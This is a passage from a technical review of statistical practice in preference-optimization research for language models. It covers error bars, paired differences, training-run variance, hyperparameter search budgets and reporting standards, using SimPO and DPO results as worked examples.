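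When a judge is no longer available, researchers who want to add a new method to the table fairly have to score every method again with a new judge, which they can do only if they still have all the original answers.

### Attempts to repeat earlier work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach that DPO simplifies, was also difficult to reproduce. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 implementation details. Their results improved with model size, as OpenAI's had. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also beat OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model, which they could test because OpenAI had released the model as well as its scores.

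Repeated comparisons of SimPO and DPO have often found SimPO ahead again, but by a different margin. In *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, for example, both methods scored within 1.5 points of their original AlpacaEval 2 results, but SimPO's lead was only half as large. A lead is harder to reproduce than a score because it depends on two scores, and small changes in each can add up.

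*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied online DPO, a form of preference optimization in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Active preference learning tries to use fewer labels by choosing the most informative pairs. The paper compared one version of it with random selection, keeping the prompts, starting models and number of labels the same.

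Active selection improved win rate little or not at all, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. This experiment was a new test rather than a strict reproduction, and it covered one selection rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. It gives good reason not to assume that active selection will help modern small models, but it doesn't show that earlier positive results were wrong.

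The same study shows why one retraining run may not settle a dispute. In runs that trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness with a judge called Beaver, random selection lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90. Oh and colleagues attribute the spread to a few runs in which the model's abilities collapsed. Three runs with changes of 0, 0 and −28 points, for example, would have about the same average and spread. A researcher who repeated the experiment once might see no loss or a very large one. Active selection avoided these collapses, with an average change of +0.06 points, so it may be useful for models prone to them even though it didn't raise win rates.

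### What released material makes possible

Stored judgments can remain useful after the judge model is no longer available. Stanford AIMS Lab hosts 36,000 Arena-Hard judgments under a licence that allows reuse. Researchers can use them to recalculate win rates, try another rule for ties or run paired tests without calling a judge, but not to score a new model.

Released models let other researchers run more kinds of checks. Qu and colleagues used the SimPO team's models to see how scores changed under GPT-4.1, and Song and colleagues used them to study variation between sampled answers. Neither group had to retrain SimPO or DPO. The SimPO team also released models for the older methods, which is particularly useful because later researchers can compare SimPO with those methods directly.

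Complaints from users of the released Llama 3 models led Meng and colleagues to find that their original evaluation had understated losses in benchmark scores. In the original tests, which put five worked examples in each prompt, the SimPO model lost 0.6 points on MMLU and 13.0 on GSM8K. On ZeroEval, which gives no examples, the same model lost 6.8 and 21.1 points.

Meng and colleagues suggested a mismatched chat template as one possible reason for the lower mathematics scores, but their follow-up makes it unlikely to be the main cause. When they halved the learning rate and kept the same ZeroEval setup, almost all of the drop in GSM8K scores disappeared.

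## Proposed statistical and reporting standards

When a second team repeats a comparison and finds a smaller lead, the cause may be different prompts, new answers, new verdicts or a new training run. Each of these adds random variation, and most published error bars cover only some of it. Suppose a researcher tests two methods on the same $n$ prompts, with $R$ training runs per method, $K$ answers per prompt from each trained model and $J$ verdicts per answer. The variance (the squared standard error) of the difference $D$ between the two average scores is roughly

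$$\text{Var}(D) \approx \frac{v_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{answer}}}{nKR} + \frac{v_{\text{verdict}}}{nKJR} + \frac{v_{\text{run}}}{R}$$

Each $v$ measures how much the difference varies from one prompt, answer, verdict or training run to the next. The last term does not contain $n$, so adding prompts cannot reduce it.

| How researchers calculate the error bar | Prompts | Answers | Verdicts | Training runs |
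|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across prompts, one sampled answer each | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Spread across new answers to the same prompts | no | yes | yes | no |
| Spread across training runs, same prompts | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Resampling of both prompts and training runs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

AlpacaEval's standard error belongs in the first row. None of these error bars accounts for systematic errors, such as a judge's bias toward markdown, which push every repetition in the same direction.

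Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns against using the spread of repeated tests on fixed questions as the only error bar. Suppose two models each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Repeating the test would show no variation, but with 100 new questions each score would typically move by about 5 points. A lead of 2 is therefore weak evidence that the second model is better.

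Researchers can't substitute variation between training runs for variation between questions either. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On NQ, a question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance variation in the questions would produce, while on HellaSwag fewer did.

### The standard error of a difference

With Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 40.5% and R-DPO's was 37.8%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. The error of the 2.7-point difference depends on how often the two models do well on the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and calculating the standard error of those differences. The same result follows from the two separate errors and the correlation $r$ between the models' scores across prompts:

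$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B} = 1.4\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

| Correlation $r$ | Standard error of the difference | Lead in standard errors | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 1.4 | −1.2 to 6.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 points | 1.6 | −0.7 to 6.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 points | 1.9 | 0.0 to 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 points | 2.7 | 0.8 to 4.6 |

The lead reaches the usual 5% significance level only if $r$ is above about 0.52, and the SimPO paper does not report $r$. Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired difference has about the same standard error as one model's score. Here that means an $r$ of 0.5, which would leave the lead just short of significance. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so it may not hold for win rates.

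Random sampling also limits $r$, because chance variation in one model's wording is independent of chance variation in the other's. If SimPO's and R-DPO's raw win rates varied as much across sampling runs as Song and colleagues found for the starting model (a standard deviation of 0.88 points), $r$ could not exceed about 0.6, and the lead would be at most 2.2 standard errors. Both limits would be somewhat higher if preference optimization had made the answers less variable, but the result would still be borderline.

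Meng and colleagues write that SimPO "consistently and significantly outperforms existing approaches". They print an error for each model but no test of a difference, so "significantly" is best read as "substantially". Their published errors allow a rough test against the best older method on raw win rate:

| Starting model | Best older method | SimPO's lead | In standard errors, $r=0$ | In standard errors, $r=0.5$ |
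|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | R-DPO | 8.0 points | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO | 6.0 points | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | DPO | 4.8 points | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | DPO | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 1.9 |

With three of the starting models, chance in the prompts and answers is unlikely to explain the lead, which exceeds the 2.7 standard errors required after a Bonferroni correction for eight older methods. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out. If a method's win rate had a standard deviation of 2 points from run to run, the Llama-3-Base lead would drop from 4.2 to 1.6 standard errors.

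The formula doesn't apply directly to length-controlled win rates, which come from a regression. Researchers can use a paired bootstrap instead. They draw 805 prompts at random with replacement, keep both models' results on each one, redo the length correction for each model and record the difference between the two win rates. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

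### Overlapping intervals

On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, the SimPO paper gives a 95% interval of 32.0% to 35.9% for SimPO and 30.9% to 35.3% for R-DPO. The intervals overlap almost completely, and the 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much, since it would be significant only if the correlation $r$ between the two methods' scores were above about 0.95.

Intervals can also overlap when the difference is real. IPO's interval in the same experiment is 28.4% to 32.8%, which overlaps with SimPO's between 32.0% and 32.8%. But SimPO's lead of 3.3 points is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference if the scores are uncorrelated, and 3.1 if $r$ is 0.5. Two 95% intervals of equal width overlap until the scores differ by 3.9 times the standard error of a single score, but the difference becomes significant at 2.8 times that standard error if the scores are uncorrelated, and at 2.0 times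 if $r$ is 0.5.

When models are compared with a fixed opponent, each model's error bar describes its comparison with that opponent. Wang points out that two similar models can each differ greatly from the opponent but very little from each other. One error bar per model therefore isn't enough for every comparison in a table. Wang proposes calculating a paired error for every pair of models, which requires benchmark maintainers to release results for individual questions.

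### More prompts or more answers

Miller also gives a formula for the number of prompts needed to detect a difference of $\delta$:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' expected scores. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances from sampling answers, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt. For a two-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions.

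If SimPO and R-DPO have an $r$ of 0.5, AlpacaEval's 805 prompts are enough to detect a difference of about 3.9 points with 80% probability. A true lead of 2.7 points would reach significance only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,700 prompts.

Sampling more answers could take less work than writing more prompts. If the standard deviation of 0.88 points applies to both models, randomness in the sampled answers accounts for nearly four-fifths of the variance of their difference. Averaging four answers per prompt would then cut the standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 points, but would require 2,415 extra judgments per model. Wang found a similar pattern across many tests with checkable answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by 8 points in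 a paired test. When the paired test also used averaged answers, 2 to 4 points were enough.

Researchers who average several answers to the same prompt should treat the average as one score. Counting every answer as an independent result would make the error bar too small.

Miller's advice not to lower the temperature just to reduce noise conflicts with the case for greedy decoding in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of 1, the variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from sampling and would shrink if scores were averaged over more answers per question. At a temperature of 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but extra answers can't reduce any of it. Greedy decoding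 still makes sense if users will run the model that way.

Standard errors also need adjusting when prompts are related. Arena-Hard v0.1 has two prompts from each of 250 topics, so its 500 results may not be independent. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within a group. If the results for the two prompts on each topic had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 10% larger. The effect is much greater when groups are large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised one standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

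### Small samples and extreme win rates

The usual 95% confidence interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

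For plain wins and losses they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed win rate and $z$ is 1.96. The formula pulls the middle of the interval towards 50%, most strongly when $n$ is small.

| Result | Win rate | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
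|---|---|---|---|
| 27 wins in 30 | 90.0% | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 9 wins in 500 | 1.8% | 0.6% to 3.0% | 0.9% to 3.4% |
| 326 wins in 805 | 40.5% | 37.1% to 43.9% | 37.2% to 43.9% |

The first row could be a small human study, and its normal interval extends above 100%. The second row matches the score that Qu and colleagues measured for SimPO on Arena-Hard v2.0, treated here as a simple win rate. Even with 500 prompts, the normal interval is too low when wins are this rare. In the last row, which has AlpacaEval's size and SimPO's win rate, the choice of interval makes little difference.

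Bowyer and colleagues' phrase "fairly catastrophic" overstates the shortfall in coverage at 100 questions, where the error rate is 7.5% instead of 5%, but their advice takes almost no effort to follow. Miller's paired formula is adequate for most comparisons on AlpacaEval, while human studies with a few dozen labels need the more careful methods. The Wilson interval does not apply to ties or to a judge's probabilities.

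### A handful of training runs

Reinforcement learning researchers faced the problem of expensive training runs before alignment researchers did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the results would vary. Published papers on this benchmark had mostly used three or five runs, but estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100. The published ranking of two of the algorithms was probably wrong.

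Since few laboratories can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting intervals from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the training runs separately for each task. In preference optimization, each starting model could be treated as a task. The method can't make up for missing data, and with three runs its intervals were still too narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and limits the influence of a single outlier. In preference optimization, however, the discarded runs may be the ones users most need to know about. If one run in ten collapsed, as a few did in experiments by Oh and colleagues, the interquartile mean would leave it out. A plot of every run's score, which Agarwal and colleagues also favour, would show it.

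Agarwal and colleagues would drop significance tests and report intervals and effect sizes, whereas Miller and Wang use both intervals and tests. SimPO's lead over R-DPO shows why intervals are useful. At an $r$ of 0.5, the test result is only "not significant", which a reader could take to mean the methods are equal. The interval of 0.0 to 5.4 points shows that the data are also compatible with a large advantage. When a paper makes dozens of comparisons, though, readers still need some protection against singling out differences that arose by chance.

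### Results as a function of the tuning budget

Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose replacing the single best score with a curve that shows the best score a researcher could expect after trying $n$ settings. They estimate it from the scores of all $N$ settings actually tried, sorted from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(N)}$:

$$\hat E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\tfrac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\tfrac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right]$$

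Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. It allows the same setting to appear more than once in a sample, which makes the best setting more likely to be missing. Their unbiased version counts only samples of distinct settings:

$$\hat E_n = \sum_{i=n}^{N} v_{(i)}\,\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

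Suppose four DPO settings score 36%, 38%, 40% and 44%, and four settings of a new method score 41%, 41.5%, 42% and 42.5%.

| Settings tried | DPO, original | New method, original | DPO, unbiased | New method, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5% | 41.8% | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 42.1% | 41.7% | 42.2% |
| 3 | 42.0% | 42.2% | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| 4 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 42.5% |

The new method is better with one or two training runs, and DPO is better with four. With three runs, the two formulas give different rankings. Four settings are too few for a real study, but the example shows why researchers may not be able to say which method is better without specifying the number of training runs.

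The SimPO paper publishes its search ranges, so readers can count the possible combinations: 48 for SimPO, 48 for R-DPO and 12 for DPO, including the four learning rates. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier tuning example, the best of 48 would on average beat the best of 12 by about 1.8 points even if the methods were equally good. The number of combinations might therefore explain part of SimPO's lead over DPO, but not its lead over R-DPO. Publishing the score of every setting would let readers draw the full curves.

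Dodge and colleagues used their approach to estimate the budgets used in earlier work. In one case the baselines' budget was too small, and in another the researchers had used about 18 GPU-days of tuning without reporting it.

### Conference checklists and current practice

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has authors complete a reporting checklist. One question in the copy attached to *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) is whether the paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines for this question, authors should state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, what assumptions they made, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The guidelines are almost the same in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026).

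These are sensible requirements, but a paper can meet them without supporting its main claim. Authors may answer "Yes" when their error bars reflect only variation across prompts, and the guidelines do not require an interval on the difference between two methods. SimPO (NeurIPS 2024), for example, reports error bars only for individual models.

Surveys of the wider field suggest that reporting remains poor. Miller noted in 2024 that error bars were mostly missing from question-and-answer tests, and Bowyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers rarely measure the uncertainty of benchmark results. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of command-line tasks, for confidence intervals that ignore the limited number of questions. These are expert impressions, not counts of how many papers comply.

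Some method papers from 2026 are more careful. Khorasani and colleagues tuned their methods on 500 prompts separate from the 400 and 800 used for evaluation. They computed intervals with a paired bootstrap and labeled them as conditional on the trained models, meaning that the intervals leave out training variation. When two of their variants swapped ranks between the 400 and 800 prompts, they concluded that they had not established which was better. But they trained with only one seed and did not retune every baseline exhaustively. Their method also needs five auxiliary models, so an equal number of final training steps does not mean equal compute.

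Oh and colleagues reported the spread of their results across seeds and released their code, training recipes and trained models. Mohsin and colleagues trained with three seeds, but the error bars on their win-rate plot show variability "across evaluation batches and runs". Because the error bars combine the two, readers can't tell how much a new training run would change the result.

### A reporting list for preference optimization

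Miller suggests a standard table for comparisons, with a row for each pair of models and columns for the difference, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation. A paper on preference optimization needs that table and several other items:

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Paired differences between methods, with intervals and correlations | Treating overlapping intervals as proof of a tie |
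| The sources of variation in each error bar | Expecting a new training run to fall within an interval that covers only prompts |
| Every training run's score, and a check that seeds change the data order | Averages that hide a collapse, or identical runs that look stable |
| Every setting tried for each method, with its score | Crediting the loss function with the benefit of a larger search |
| Separate prompts for tuning and for the final test | Presenting a lucky tuning score as the method's real performance |
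| The judge's exact version and instructions, and the rules for ties and answer order | Comparing scores that different procedures produced |
| Raw and length-controlled win rates, answer lengths and decoding settings | Mistaking a change in length or temperature for better training |
| Human verdicts on a random sample of both methods' answers | Missing a judge's bias towards one method |
| Separate results on tests with checkable answers | Overlooking abilities that training has damaged |
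| All answers and verdicts, prompt by prompt | Leaving later researchers unable to test a difference or use a new judge |

Even small changes to the judge's instructions can affect results. In the DPO summarization study, slightly longer instructions raised DPO's win rate by 7 points. Tests with checkable answers guard against a weak judge. When Oh and colleagues trained against DeBERTa, a small reward model, win rates often passed 90% while average accuracy on standard benchmarks could fall by more than 10 points.

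### What small laboratories can afford

Paired differences and complete result files require almost no computing, so a small budget is no reason to omit them. Extra training runs are more expensive. This table shows the 95% interval for the difference between two methods if each has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1 point, with variation from the prompts left out:

| Training runs per method | Width of the interval |
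|---|---|
| 2 | ±4.3 points |
| 3 | ±2.3 points |
| 5 | ±1.5 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points |

Going from two runs to three nearly halves the interval, mainly because two runs give such a poor estimate of the variation. Five runs are a reasonable target for the new method and its closest competitor. Repeating every method in a large table is less useful, since most are not close to the lead.

Using five seeds adds little to the cost for a laboratory that already tunes its methods. The search ranges in the SimPO paper allow 244 combinations across nine methods for each starting model. If a team trained all of them, four more runs each for SimPO, DPO and R-DPO would add 12 runs, or 5%. If a laboratory trains each method only once at default settings, five seeds would multiply its training cost by five, and some of that money would probably be better spent on tuning the baseline. The 7-billion-parameter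 runs in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* cost about $17 each, although training a full model on a larger dataset costs more.

Testing several starting models can partly replace extra seeds, because each one requires a new training run for every method. SimPO's four length-controlled leads over DPO average 5.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 6.8 if they are treated as independent repetitions. Chance variation between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. The interval doesn't account for the shared prompts or for DPO's smaller hyperparameter search.

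Human labels require people's time more than computing power. At three minutes per comparison, the 783 labels needed to detect a 55% to 45% split would take about 39 hours, and 200 labels would take 10. If people and the judge agree 67% of the time, as they did in the DPO study with the longer instructions, 200 labels are enough to estimate the judge's error in a win rate to within about 8 points. A laboratory could then detect an error as large as the 11 points found with the shorter instructions, but not the 4 points that remained with the longer ones. A small laboratory can use 200 labels to screen out a badly biased judge, but not to determine whether a 2-point lead is real.
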